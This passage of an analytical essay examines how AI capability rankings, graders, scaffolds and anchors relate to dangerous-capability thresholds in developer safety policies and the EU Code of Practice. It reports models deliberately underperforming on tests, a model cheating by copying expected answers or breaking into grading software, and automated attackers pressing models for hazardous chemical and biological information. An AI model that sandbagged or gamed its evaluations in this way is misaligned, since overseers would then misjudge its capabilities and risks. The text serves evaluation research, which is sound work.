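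Someone can have good evidence for each step from a score to a danger and still not have shown that the score predicts the danger. One study might show that a model's score on hacking exercises predicts its success on similar exercises, and another might show that criminals with a certain product do more damage than criminals without it. Even if both are right, they don't show that a high-scoring model makes criminals more dangerous, because the first is about a model working alone and the second is about people using a product. Reynolds mentions companies that advertised their legal research tools as free of hallucinations (invented facts or citations) because of how they had built them. Researchers later found hallucinations in more than 17% of queries.

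Raw success rates provide the absolute number that rankings lack, but someone still has to establish how that number relates to the threshold, and a larger sample of the same test won't do that.

### Rankings with some verdicts

One way to connect the ranking to the threshold is to examine a few models closely and decide whether each is above the threshold. This could involve months of expert testing or a demonstration that nobody disputes. Either way, the observations link the ranking to the threshold, so the third premise is false.

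Suppose ten models are ranked from best to worst. Evaluators judge the fourth to be below the threshold, so the fifth to the tenth must be below it too. They judge the second to be above it, so the first must be too. Only the third model's status is still unknown. The two judgments have reduced the threshold's possible positions in the ranking from 11 to two, and have settled the status of seven models that nobody examined.

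If the evaluators can choose which models to examine, four verdicts are always enough to classify all ten. They start near the middle of the ranking, and each verdict rules out about half of the remaining possibilities. This could save a lot of work, because the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for evaluating a model for most risks.

The model a developer most wants to know about is usually a new one that outranks all the others. If any earlier model was above the threshold, the new one is too. If every earlier model was below it, the ranking can't show whether the new one is above it, however many earlier models the evaluators examined. OpenAI's decision about Astra in August 2026 involved both situations. The company had already placed GPT-5.6 Sol at High in cybersecurity, so a more capable model had to be at least High. But no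 earlier model had reached Critical, so OpenAI had to examine Astra itself to find out whether it had.

Reasoning from verdicts in this way works only if the ranking measures the same single capability as the threshold, the models are in the right order, and the verdicts are sound.

Ranking errors matter most for models ranked next to one that evaluators have judged. Suppose evaluators have judged the fourth-ranked model to be below the threshold. If the fifth-ranked model is really better than the fourth, it may be above the threshold, although the ranking implies that it is below. Such errors are easy to make when models have similar capabilities. Ho and colleagues estimate a capability of 2.51 for both OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4, and their top ten models are within about 0.2 units of one another. An evaluator can allow for this by extending a "below" verdict only to models that are worse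 by clearly more than the margin of error, but this leaves more models without a verdict.

### Passed and failed tests

Evidence that a model is above a capability threshold is usually better than evidence that it is below one. A model that completes a task has shown that it can do it, but if the model fails, someone else may still be able to make it succeed. For this reason, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests can establish a lower bound on what a model can do but not an upper bound.

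Their example is GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model. On CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark for finding and exploiting security flaws, it initially exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, common flaws in which a program writes more data into a block of memory than the block can hold. Another project, Naptime, then gave the same model better scaffolding, the software that supplies a model with tools and organises its work. The model exploited 71% of the flaws on the first attempt and all of them when it could try several times. The first result reflected the scaffolding as much as the model, so it was not good evidence that the model was below some threshold for hacking.

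Passing a test isn't conclusive either if the model remembered the answer or the test was easier than the real task. Barnett and Thiergart note that a model that answers 60% of questions on a standard cybersecurity test will probably do about as well on other questions from the same set, but real tasks don't come from that set. A pass is still much stronger evidence that a model has a capability than a failure is that it lacks one, because a capable model can fail for many reasons.

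Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, put this asymmetry into a formula. They imagine tests ordered by the severity of the danger they can reveal, and they estimate a model's level of danger from the most severe test that it passes. They assume that a model always fails tests above its true level. It may or may not pass those below, depending on how sensitive the tests are. The estimate can therefore be too low but never too high. The chance of noticing that a model has crossed a threshold is

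P(detection) = 1 − e^−S

where S is the sensitivity of the tests, added up from the threshold to the model's true level. A model exactly at the threshold has an S of zero, so the tests have no chance of detecting the crossing. If S is 0.5, the chance is 39%. It rises to 63% when S is 1, and to 95% when S is 3. A developer can raise S by building better tests just above the threshold, but otherwise the model has to go well past the threshold before anyone is likely to notice.

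These probabilities don't depend on how anyone numbers the scale of danger. Doubling every number on the scale would double the distance between the threshold and the model but halve the sensitivity per unit, so S would stay the same. Bova and colleagues expect it to be hard to find out how sensitive real tests are. Their formula also places all dangers on a single scale, which makes it simpler than most real decisions.

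When a model fails a test, the result is weaker evidence that it lacks a dangerous ability if someone else could get more out of it than the evaluators did. To assess the risk of misuse by people, evaluators only need to be better at getting dangerous work out of the model than the people who might misuse it. Barnett and Thiergart think this is possible in principle, because evaluators can use versions of the model without safety training and can train it further on dangerous tasks. Evaluators lose this advantage if attackers steal the model, and Barnett and Thiergart doubt that evaluators could match a well-resourced state in any case. They also doubt that the evaluations of 2024 met the standard. Failures are even weaker evidence about what a model could do when acting on its own, because it might use abilities that no evaluator had found, or deliberately do badly on the test.

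In the example with ten models, suppose someone finds better scaffolding and the fourth model turns out to be above the threshold. The third model, whose status was open, must then be above it too. Evaluators had placed the fifth to tenth models below the threshold only because they had judged the fourth to be below it, so the status of those models is open again. Evaluators may also need to repeat the ranking, since the new scaffolding could help some models more than others.

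### Specialised models

So far the ranking and the threshold have concerned the same capability. But safety policies usually set thresholds for particular domains, such as hacking or biology, while the best-known rankings average over many kinds of task.

The ECI's errors show how this can go wrong. It tends to underestimate the scores of Claude models on SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing bugs in real software, and of Gemini models on GeoBench, which uses images. Ho and colleagues read this as weak evidence that Anthropic focuses more on code and Google DeepMind more on images. They also cite Greg Burnham's analysis of nearly the same data, in which two numbers per model accounted for most of the variation in scores. The first was roughly general capability, and the second, which he called "Claudiness", was strength at coding combined with weakness at vision and mathematics.

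These are exceptions to a strong general pattern. The one-number formula explained an average of 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% on those with more than 25. A model that is much better overall is therefore probably better in any given domain. But thresholds often have to separate models that are close overall, and specialisation can matter more than their small overall difference.

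Take two imaginary models, with an overall score that is the average of coding and vision:

| Model | Coding | Vision | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3.0 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| Q | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

Suppose a hacking threshold is at 2.5 in coding. Evaluators examine Q and correctly judge it to be below the threshold. P ranks below Q overall, which suggests that P is below the threshold too, but it is above. The conclusion about P is false, even though the ranking and the judgment about Q are both correct, because the models were ranked overall rather than by coding.

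Ranking the models on coding alone would fix this example. Choosing a single ranking is harder when a threshold involves several skills in unknown proportions, as making a biological weapon presumably does. A more cautious rule is to infer that a model is below the threshold only if it does no better on any relevant test than a model already judged to be below. This rule would have prevented the mistake about P, because P is better than Q at coding, and it doesn't require anyone to decide how much each skill counts. It works if being better at one of the skills never makes a model less dangerous, and if the tests cover all the skills that matter.

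This caution makes many pairs of models impossible to compare. If model P is better at one thing and model Q at another, a verdict on either one shows nothing about the other. Adding tests reduces the chance that the evaluators have missed an important skill, but it also reduces the chance that one model does no better than another on every test.

### Comparison with earlier models in current rules

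Anthropic uses comparisons mainly to decide when to look at a model more closely. It publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Between reports, it must publish an analysis of any model it releases that is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. It must do the same within 30 days for a model in internal use whose risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those it has analysed. To apply these rules, Anthropic only has to rank the models and roughly estimate the gap between them. The regular reports separately discuss whether a model has crossed one of the thresholds and the absolute level of risk that remains after safeguards.

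An earlier version of the policy, from October 2024, put a number on the comparison. It called for a comprehensive assessment whenever "effective compute" had grown fourfold, or after six months of improvements to the training that follows a model's initial training. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. A fourfold increase is a ratio, so the rule didn't need a fixed point on a scale of capability. The same revision dropped a requirement for a sixfold buffer between tested models and the thresholds. Anthropic explained that the science of evaluation was not yet mature enough to predict precisely how large the buffer should be. This is what one would expect if a developer can measure the distance between two models but not the distance from either to a threshold.

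Anthropic also restricts another use of comparison, the argument that a model adds little risk because other companies' models are already dangerous. If a decision to go ahead relies heavily on this argument, Anthropic's board and an independent trust must explicitly approve the risk report. Anthropic also says it will acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute risks, even if they add little to the total risk.

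The European Code of Practice relies on comparison much more directly. It lets a developer skip some obligations, such as bringing in outside evaluators or publishing a summary of its report on the model, if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To qualify, the model must score no higher than the reference model on each of a set of relevant benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. This is the cautious rule for several skills. The Code also requires that the developer foresee no materially different way for the model to cause harm, know of no other difference between the models that would materially increase the risk, and leave a wide enough safety margin for uncertainty.

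The judgment that a new model's risks are acceptable rests on the reference model. Normally the reference model must have gone through a full risk assessment that found its risks acceptable, and the EU's AI Office must have received the report. A model that used the exemption has not gone through the full assessment, so it apparently can't serve as a reference for the next one. This should stop a developer from approving a long series of models, each only slightly more capable than the last. However, models that were on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 can serve as references without a full assessment, provided that the developer knows enough about them and has no other reason to think their risks are unacceptable. For those models, the judgment may rest on little more than a lack of known problems.

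The Code's testing requirements also reflect how little a model's failure on a test proves. Developers have to draw out a model's abilities with methods that are at least state of the art, that match what people trying to misuse it could achieve, and that reduce the chance that it deliberately underperforms. If a reference model later stops qualifying as one, the developer has six months to find another or carry out the full assessment.

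The exemption lets a developer disregard small increases in capability only if they don't materially increase the risk, and the developer can't establish that from benchmark scores alone. A model that clearly outscores every available reference model on even one of the benchmarks doesn't qualify and needs its own assessment.

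## Why evaluations agree on the order of models and disagree on thresholds

Rules that compare a new model with an older one, like the exemption in the European Code, work best if different evaluations put models in the same order, and to a fair extent they do. But two evaluations can rank the models in the same order and still disagree about which ones are above a threshold, because one may rate all the models higher than the other does.

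### How far rankings agree

Epoch AI compared the model rankings from about 15 benchmarks, chosen so that every pair had at least five models in common. It used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, around 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The median correlation was 0.73. Benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, agreed slightly more (0.79) than those in different categories (0.68). Epoch AI cites this agreement as a reason to summarise capability in a single index.

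The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) also ranks models in much the same order as Chatbot Arena. Gringras and Salahshoor found a rank correlation of 0.918 across 53 models with scores on both scales. The benchmarks that go into the ECI also correlate strongly with it, with a median of 0.90, but this is expected because Epoch AI calculates the index from them. The agreement with Chatbot Arena is better evidence because its ratings come from visitors voting for the answer they prefer, which is quite different from marking a test.

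Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They ran 61 fairly small language models on 24 benchmarks and reported strong disagreement between the rankings, even when the benchmarks tested similar skills. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of models that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average was 0.52, which means that, leaving ties aside, two rankings put about 76% of pairs in the same order. Tau was 0.55 between the two mathematics benchmarks, and NQ-Open, a question-answering benchmark, averaged only 0.23 with the others.

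These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the two measures use different scales. If scores roughly follow a normal distribution, a Kendall's tau of 0.52 corresponds to a Spearman correlation of about 0.71, almost the same as Epoch AI's 0.73. Epoch AI and Zhang and colleagues therefore found similar amounts of agreement, though Epoch AI calls it a high degree of agreement and Zhang and colleagues call it strong disagreement. On the same assumption, the ECI and Chatbot Arena put about one pair of models in eight in opposite orders.

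How closely benchmark rankings need to agree depends on the decision. Almost any benchmark can show that a leading model from 2026 is more capable than one from 2023. But if another reasonable benchmark would reverse the order of a quarter of all pairs, mostly pairs of similar models, a ranking is weak evidence that a conclusion about one model also applies to the model ranked next to it.

### Why agreement can look stronger than it is

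The correlation between two benchmarks depends heavily on which models are compared. For example, two benchmarks might rank ten models, two released in each of five years. Both rank every model above all the models from earlier years, but they put the two models from each year in opposite orders. Their Spearman rank correlation would still be 0.94, because 40 of the 45 possible comparisons are between models from different years.

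Epoch AI warns about this effect in its own data. Its time horizon results, which estimate how long a task a model can complete, cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Almost any test will rank models that far apart in the same order. Another benchmark in the set, Fiction.liveBench, covers only models released since December 2024, so differences in how benchmarks rank similar models affect its correlations more. Epoch AI adds that many of the correlations use few models, and that the choice of models tested may bias them. The spread of release dates probably also contributes to the correlation of 0.918 between the ECI and Chatbot Arena.

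Model size has a similar effect. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, examined scores on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language and reasoning problems. The rank correlation between tasks averaged 0.64. It ranged from 0.11, between a task about sports and one about working out who is lying, to 0.93, between two tasks about looking up the properties of listed objects. Kearns then predicted each score from the model's number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) and correlated the part of the scores that size did not predict. The average fell to 0.48, and a few pairs of tasks became slightly negatively correlated. Much of the agreement remained, but some of it had arisen because larger models tend to do better at everything.

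Kearns also used factor analysis, a method for finding a few underlying quantities that could explain the correlations among many scores. One factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared, and it partly tracked model size. When the analysis included model size and converted the scores with the inverse of a logistic curve, two large factors replaced it, accounting for 41% and 36%. A version with converted scores but without model size gave almost the same result, 41% and 37%, so the conversion seems to have mattered more than including size. The conversion doesn't change the order of the models on any task, but it can change whether one capability appears to dominate.

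Agreement between benchmarks can also look weaker than it is because developers train their models on different data. A model trained on many questions similar to a benchmark's may outscore a better model trained on few. Zhang and colleagues tried to remove this advantage by training every model on practice questions from each benchmark before testing it. The average Kendall's tau rose from 0.52 to 0.76, and agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. NQ-Open's average tau rose from 0.23 to 0.74. A single component explained 86% of the variation in scores, up from 70%. Agreement between the benchmarks and perplexity, which OpenAI has proposed as a shared measure of capability, rose from 0.48 to 0.74.

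These results suggest that the models had something like a common order, which unequal preparation had partly hidden. The range of sizes, from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, probably also helped, since the main component followed the amount of computing power used in training. But the extra training also gives each model a second score on each benchmark, and anyone applying a threshold has to choose between them. The score without extra training is closer to what an ordinary user would get, while the score with it is closer to what a thief could get after stealing the model and training it further.

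### Generous and strict graders

Two graders can mark the same answers, rank them in a similar order, and give very different scores. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters in tests of chemical and biological misuse, using 12 commercial models and GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, as the grader.

One of their tests measures what they call defence. An automated attacker spends five rounds pressing a model for hazardous information, and GPT-4o-mini scores how well the model resisted from 0 to 100. Another test measures harm, meaning how usable the hazardous content in a model's answers is. A high score is therefore good on the first test and bad on the second. Three experts in chemical and biological safety independently scored 50 of the conversations and 50 of the answers, without knowing which model had produced them or how GPT-4o-mini had scored them.

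GPT-4o-mini ranked the items in roughly the same order as the experts did on average, with correlations of 0.777 for defence and 0.627 for harm. But its scores were 23.8 points higher for defence and 18.4 points higher for harm. Suppose a policy requires a model to score at least 60 for defence and below 60 for harm, and a model's scores match the averages in this experiment.

| Test | GPT-4o-mini's average | Experts' average | Verdict from GPT-4o-mini | Verdict from the experts |
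|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence (at least 60 required) | 82.5 | 58.7 | Acceptable | Not acceptable |
| Harm (less than 60 required) | 60.4 | 42.0 | Not acceptable | Acceptable |

GPT-4o-mini gives higher scores than the other grader on both tests, which makes the model look safer on one test and more dangerous on the other.

Jin and colleagues fitted an order-preserving curve to convert GPT-4o-mini's harm scores to the experts' scale. The 12 models' average scores ranged from 69.3 to 78.0 before the conversion and from 51.5 to 56.1 afterwards. All 12 models would therefore be above a cutoff of 60 on the original scale and below it on the experts' scale, even though the two rankings have a correlation of 0.92.

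Subtracting 23.8 from every defence score wouldn't work well as a correction, because the gap between GPT-4o-mini and the experts varied. It averaged 17 points for conversations that GPT-4o-mini judged safe, 31 for those it judged borderline, and 40 for those it judged unsafe. If GPT-4o-mini scored one conversation 90 and judged it safe, and scored another 54 and judged it unsafe, subtracting 23.8 would give about 66 and 30. Based on the average gaps, the experts would have given them about 73 and 14. The corrected score would be too low for the safe conversation and too high for the unsafe one, and the second mistake is more worrying.

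The experts don't provide a perfectly firm standard either. They agreed closely about which conversations were better, but one of them was consistently stricter. Their average defence scores were 62.9, 62.1 and 51.2, so with a cutoff of 60, the average would pass for two of them and fail for the third. Someone would have to decide whether the strict expert was right, and couldn't do so from the rankings, because all three experts rank the conversations similarly.

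Jin and colleagues also had five other AI models regrade some of the work. Their average defence scores ranked the 12 models almost exactly as GPT-4o-mini had (a correlation of 0.988). For harm, the correlation was only 0.776, partly because GPT-4o-mini scored answers from OpenAI's GPT models 7.9 points above the other graders' average, compared with 1.4 to 2.6 points for other families. This uneven scoring can change the ranking, whereas raising every model's score by the same amount would not. Jin and colleagues therefore use GPT-4o-mini to rank models and not to measure absolute risk, though the harm ranking still needs some caution.

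### Relative and absolute reliability

Generalizability theory, which comes from educational testing, has a precise way to separate errors that change an order from errors that only change a level. It divides the variation in scores into three parts. Let V be the variance due to lasting differences between the models. Let R be the variance due to anything that helps some models more than others, such as a grader's preference for one family. Let S be the variance due to anything that raises or lowers all the models together, such as a generous grader or an unusually easy set of tasks. Then

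relative reliability = V / (V + R)

absolute reliability = V / (V + R + S)

Relative reliability matters for rankings, and absolute reliability matters for comparing scores with a fixed cutoff. If V is 4, R is 1 and S is 5, the relative reliability is 0.8 and the absolute reliability is 0.4. The ranking is fairly trustworthy, but the scores depend more on the test conditions than on the models. If all the models take the test under the same conditions, comparing them will not reveal this dependence, because S shifts all their scores equally. Absolute reliability cannot be higher than relative reliability, since it counts the same errors and possibly more.

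Suppose three models score 40, 50 and 60 with one scaffold, and 60, 70 and 80 with another. The models are in the same order with the same gaps in both cases, but no model scores above a cutoff of 65 with the first scaffold, and two do with the second.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, applied the theory to tests of AI agents, in which models use tools to complete multi-step tasks. Their main data, from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, covered about 30,000 attempts at tasks from nine benchmarks, by 54 models using 13 scaffolds. They counted the same model at two levels of reasoning effort as two models. Most models had used only some of the scaffolds, and each benchmark had at most three, so the researchers used a statistical model to estimate how much of the variation came from models, tasks, scaffolds and combinations of these.

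Rankings of complete systems, meaning a particular model with a particular scaffold, were more reliable than rankings of the underlying models. Depending on the benchmark, relative reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994 for systems and between 0.148 and 0.841 for models. This is because some models work especially well with certain scaffolds, which is useful to know when choosing a finished product but is a source of error when comparing the models themselves. Hardy and colleagues also estimated how similarly two different scaffolds would rank the same models on the same tasks. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the estimates ranged from 0.151 to 0.852 across benchmarks.

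More tasks would not solve this. Suppose the variance due to particular combinations of model and scaffold is I, and the evaluators have used n scaffolds. With an unlimited number of tasks, the relative reliability for models rises only as far as

V / (V + I/n)

If I equals V and there are two scaffolds, this limit is 1/(1 + 1/2), or about 0.67. From the actual data, Hardy and colleagues calculated that adding infinitely many similar tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.097. Spreading the same number of tasks over all nine benchmarks helped more for ranking models across many kinds of work, raising the projected reliability from 0.44 to 0.75.

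These figures describe only the order of models. The formula that Hardy and colleagues use for ranking leaves out the average effect of a scaffold, because a scaffold that helps every model equally doesn't change their order. An evaluator with a fixed cutoff has to include that effect. It can be large, as when better scaffolding helped GPT-4 Turbo exploit software flaws. Ranking models reliably across scaffolds is necessary for reliably measuring their level of capability across scaffolds, but it is not sufficient.

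The choice of questions can also shift all the scores while mostly preserving the order. Jin and colleagues gave their 12 models 3,773 multiple-choice science questions, 304 of which concerned specific hazards. Accuracy on those 304 questions was lower than on the full set by 3.8 percentage points on average, and by up to 7.3, but the two rankings had a correlation of 0.93. DeepSeek-V4-Pro replaced GPT-5.5 in first place, although the gap was within the margin of error. A cutoff of 80% would therefore be stricter on the hazard questions than on the full set.

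### Deciding what counts as a success

Evaluators can give a model the same tasks with the same scaffold and still disagree about its level because they score awkward results differently. In June 2026 METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, published estimates of 11.3 hours, 71 hours, and more than 270 hours for the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it counted cheating.

A model cheats on a test if it gets credit in a way the task was meant to exclude, for instance by finding the expected answer instead of working it out. Evaluators can count the attempt as a failure, count it as a success, or leave it out. Counting cheating as success never makes a model look less capable than counting it as failure, and the difference grows with the amount of cheating. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR's highest estimate is at least 23 times its lowest. If a policy set a cutoff at 40 hours,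 about one working week, the model would be below it on one estimate and far above it on the other two.

No rule for scoring cheating is right for every purpose. If a model copies an answer, counting the attempt as a success could overstate its ability, because it hasn't shown that it could do the task honestly. But counting the attempt as a failure would understate its ability if it could have done the task and took a shortcut. A model that cheats by breaking into the software that marks the test has also shown some skill at hacking, which a cybersecurity evaluator would want to know about. The ranking of models may stay the same under a different rule if they all cheat about equally often. If one cheats much more than the others, a rule that counts cheating as success will move it up.

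Empty responses cause a similar problem. Three of the Claude models that Jin and colleagues tested for defence returned nothing in 68% to 79% of turns, apparently because a filter outside the model had blocked the reply. GPT-4o-mini gave these turns nearly full marks because the attacker had obtained nothing. With this scoring, Claude Opus 4 received 89.9 for defence. In the 76 scenarios where every turn got a visible reply, it scored 69.4. If scenarios with no visible replies are scored as zero, its average falls to 27.1, which Jin and colleagues give as a lower bound.

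Whether silence counted as a refusal also changed the order of the models. Jin and colleagues' score combines how often a model answers hazardous questions with how usable its answers are. When silence counted as a refusal, Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest (safest) score of the 12 models, at 58.3. When only refusals in words counted, it scored 73.0, worse than the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo at 69.6. Counting silence as a refusal measures the service that customers use, including its filter. Counting only refusals in words is more relevant if the developer might remove the filter or an attacker might bypass it.

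### Companies with different thresholds

Evaluators who agree completely about what a model can do may still reach different verdicts if they work under different policies. In cybersecurity, for example, OpenAI's Critical threshold describes what a model can do without human help, such as attacking hardened systems.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defined its cyber threshold by consequences: a model reached it by helping with high-impact cyberattacks enough to cause severe additional expected harm. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had no formal threshold for cyberattacks, but listed them among the capabilities that needed further investigation and might require stronger safeguards. So a model could have reached OpenAI's High level in cybersecurity without crossing any formal cyber threshold in Anthropic's policy.

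Differences in wording also matter when two companies both have a threshold. A model might be able to find and exploit new flaws in well-defended systems by itself, but need so much computing power that attackers would do just as well to hire human experts. Such a model seems to meet OpenAI's description of Critical, but it might not meet Google DeepMind's threshold because it would add little to the harm that attackers can already do.

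Another model might be unable to find new flaws but able to guide thousands of inexperienced criminals through attacks on hospitals and small businesses that haven't fixed old ones. The additional harm could be severe, so the model could meet Google DeepMind's threshold. It would not meet OpenAI's description of Critical, though it would presumably reach High.

OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds are meant to be ordered, so a model that reaches Critical has also passed High. Thresholds from different companies need not be ordered this way. In these examples, each model meets a threshold that the other doesn't, so no single ranking of the two models could be right for both policies. Knowing how capable the models are would not remove the disagreement, because it is partly about which capabilities matter and partly about what attackers would do with them.

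### "Proficient" pupils in different states

American schools have long had a version of the same problem. Every state tests its pupils in reading and mathematics and reports how many are "proficient", but states can choose their own tests and cutoffs. A pupil who is proficient in one state might not be in another. The percentages alone can't show whether a state with a higher rate has better pupils or an easier standard.

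The National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), a federal agency, compares the states' standards using the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a test that samples of pupils take in every state. If 70% of a state's pupils count as proficient on the state's own test, the NCES places the state's cutoff at the NAEP score that 70% of its pupils reach, which is the 30th percentile. If only 40% count as proficient in another state with the same distribution of NAEP scores, that state's cutoff is at the 60th percentile. The NCES has repeatedly found that states' cutoffs fall at widely different points on the NAEP scale, and that most are below NAEP's own Proficient level.

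The method needs only the order of the scores on each test, so the two tests can use different units. But the same population of pupils must have taken both, and the tests must measure roughly the same thing. The method also shows only how strict each state's standard is compared with the others, not what a child needs to be able to read by the age of ten.

Gringras and Salahshoor used much the same method to move a cutoff between scales of AI capability. They counted a paper as out of date on capability if the model it tested was at least 12 ECI points behind the best one available. A 12-point gap was at the 53rd percentile of the gaps in their collection of papers. To repeat the analysis with other scales, they took the gap at the same percentile, which was 94.7 points on Chatbot Arena's scale and 5.0 points on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, another company that rates models.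 The original 12 points came from four pairs of successive major model versions, between which the average improvement was roughly that size. Matching percentiles can convert a cutoff to a new scale, but the first cutoff has to be chosen some other way.

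## How many anchors a scale needs, and how they fail

Choosing the first cutoff takes one or more anchors, depending on which changes of scale leave the data unchanged. Anchors can fail, especially on a scale people want to use for years.

### Counting the anchors

A thermometer with the wrong numbers on it still ranks things from cold to hot. Suppose a dairy has to heat its milk to 72°C, and the marks on its thermometer are exactly one degree apart, but the numbers are all off by the same unknown amount. One anchor is enough to correct them. If the thermometer reads 12 in melting ice, which is at 0°C, every reading is 12 degrees too high. Milk that reads 90 is therefore at 78°C, which is hot enough.

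A second thermometer has evenly spaced marks, but nobody knows how many degrees apart they are. It reads 12 in melting ice and 50 in the milk, so the milk is 38 marks above freezing. That means 38 degrees if the marks are one degree apart and 76 if they are two degrees apart. The dairy needs another anchor to find the spacing. If the thermometer reads 62 in boiling water, 50 marks cover 100 degrees, so the marks are two degrees apart and the milk is at 76.

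The marks on a third thermometer are unevenly spaced, so its readings only put temperatures in order. With ice and boiling water as anchors, the dairy can tell only that the milk is between 0 and 100 degrees. Other anchors can narrow the range. If the thermometer reads 47 at 70 degrees and 52 at 75 degrees, milk that reads 45 is too cold and milk that reads 55 is hot enough, but milk that reads 50 could be either. To settle every case, the dairy has to find the reading at exactly 72 degrees. If that is 49, any milk that reads 49 or more is hot enough, and the dairy doesn't need the other anchors.

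| Changes that the data allow | Anchors that settle every verdict |
|---|---|
| A shift | One, anywhere on the scale |
| A shift and a change of unit | Two at different points, or one at the threshold |
| Any order-preserving transformation | One at the threshold (others only give bounds) |

Multiplying all strengths by a constant belongs in the first row, because it is a shift on the logarithmic scale.

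These counts assume that the anchors are exact. When they aren't, their positions matter. Suppose the dairy had used water at 10 degrees as its second anchor instead of boiling water, and someone had recorded the reading as 17.5 when it was 17. Each mark would then seem to be worth 10/5.5, or about 1.8 degrees, and the milk would seem to be at 69 degrees, which is too cold. The same half-mark error at the boiling point would have changed the result by less than one degree.

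AI evaluators are often in this position because thresholds tend to describe abilities beyond those of the models people know best. Suppose a policy sets a threshold at a 50% success rate on a long hacking exercise that is too expensive to run on every model. An old model succeeds 12% of the time, which is −2 in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of success). A new model scores 2.5 units higher than the old one on some index. If each unit of the index adds 1 to the log-odds, the new model's log-odds are 0.5, so it should succeed 62% of the time, which is above the threshold.

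But the exercise may have a different slope, and a second anchor can reveal it. A third model, one unit above the old one, succeeds 18% of the time, so its log-odds are −1.5. Each unit of the index therefore adds only 0.5 to the log-odds. The new model's log-odds are then −0.75, and its predicted success rate is 32%, which is below the threshold. Without an assumption about the shape of the curve, the two anchors show only that the new model should succeed at least 18% of the time, which leaves open whether it reaches the threshold.

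Anchors in one domain don't help in another. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) describes a form of item response theory that gives each model a separate capability in every domain. This approach needs an added constraint to fix the location and scale of those capabilities, so ten separate domains involve twenty free choices, two for each domain. A policy with thresholds for both hacking and biology would need anchors for each.

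### Two named models

Epoch AI gave two models the values 130 and 150, which are enough to set the scale's shift and unit but are only labels. A dairy could likewise label the temperatures of two jugs of milk 130 and 150, then place a third at 140, and still not know whether any of the milk was safe to drink.

One way to tell an anchor from a label is to ask whether it could be wrong. Suppose a cutoff is based on the claim that GPT-5 succeeds half the time at a certain hacking exercise. If that claim turned out to be false, the cutoff would have to move. GPT-5's index value of 150 is a label because it can't be wrong in this way, since Epoch AI defined the scale to give GPT-5 that value.

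### Pass marks and grades

The pass marks in a grading scheme can also anchor a scale. AI developers often have one language model judge another's answers, then train the judged model on the verdicts. Cole (2026), in *Binarization Flattens the Score Space*, treats each verdict as a comparison between a hidden score and a fixed pass mark, and works out how much can be inferred about the scores from the verdicts.

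Suppose the pass mark is 60, and the hidden scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. The pass mark is one standard deviation above the mean, so about 16% of answers pass. The same would be true if the mean were 40 and the standard deviation 20. This change, which Cole calls a stretch, doubles every score's distance from the pass mark but moves no score across it. The single pass mark therefore fixes one point on the scale, 60, but not the size of its unit.

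Now suppose the judge gives partial credit for scores between 40 and 60. In the first case, about 84% of answers score above 40, and in the second only 50% do, so the grades distinguish the two cases. If 16% of answers score above 60 and 84% score above 40, then 60 is one standard deviation (s) above the mean (m) and 40 is one below it:

m + s = 60

m − s = 40

The only solution is a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. The pass mark alone gave one equation for these two unknowns.

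Cole proves a general version for a judge that marks several criteria at once. The theorem has these assumptions:

- The hidden scores on all the criteria are jointly normal, both before and after any change.
- No criterion's score is an exact combination of the others.
- The thresholds between grades stay where they are, and the grades keep their labels.

On these assumptions, if a criterion has only pass and fail, its scores can be stretched around the pass mark without changing how often any combination of verdicts occurs. More answers don't help, and neither do more pass/fail criteria, since the scores on each one can be stretched independently. Adding a third grade to a criterion prevents this for that criterion.

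The result depends heavily on the assumption that scores are normally distributed. Without it, any change to the scores that preserves their order and leaves the thresholds in place also leaves every grade the same. The answers that received partial credit could all have scores near 41, or all near 59. As with the thermometer with uneven marks, extra grades would narrow the range of possible scores but not determine them exactly.

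The thresholds also have to stay fixed, and in Cole's experiments they moved somewhat. Cole trained a small Qwen model on mathematics and science problems, and a larger Qwen model judged its answers on seven criteria. After accounting for changes that the statistical model could explain, thresholds still drifted by up to 0.236 on the mathematics problems, compared with the roughly 0.029 that sampling noise would typically produce. The statistical model fitted both sets of problems only approximately, and it failed on a third set about health.

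The experiments confirmed the theorem in artificial cases. Cole stretched the scores on each criterion in each of the two sets, 14 stretches in all. None changed the pass/fail results, but all changed the three-grade results. A test on 1,024 answers would have detected a stretch by a factor of 1.5 at least 96.5% of the time, but the test used both distributions, which a real evaluator wouldn't know in advance.

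Some changes cannot be detected with any number of grades. For example, a flattering style might raise the score on every criterion in the same proportions as a real improvement would. Cole constructed two cases in which the distributions of grades were identical but the implied accuracy of the answers differed by 18 percentage points.

### Norm-referenced and criterion-referenced scales

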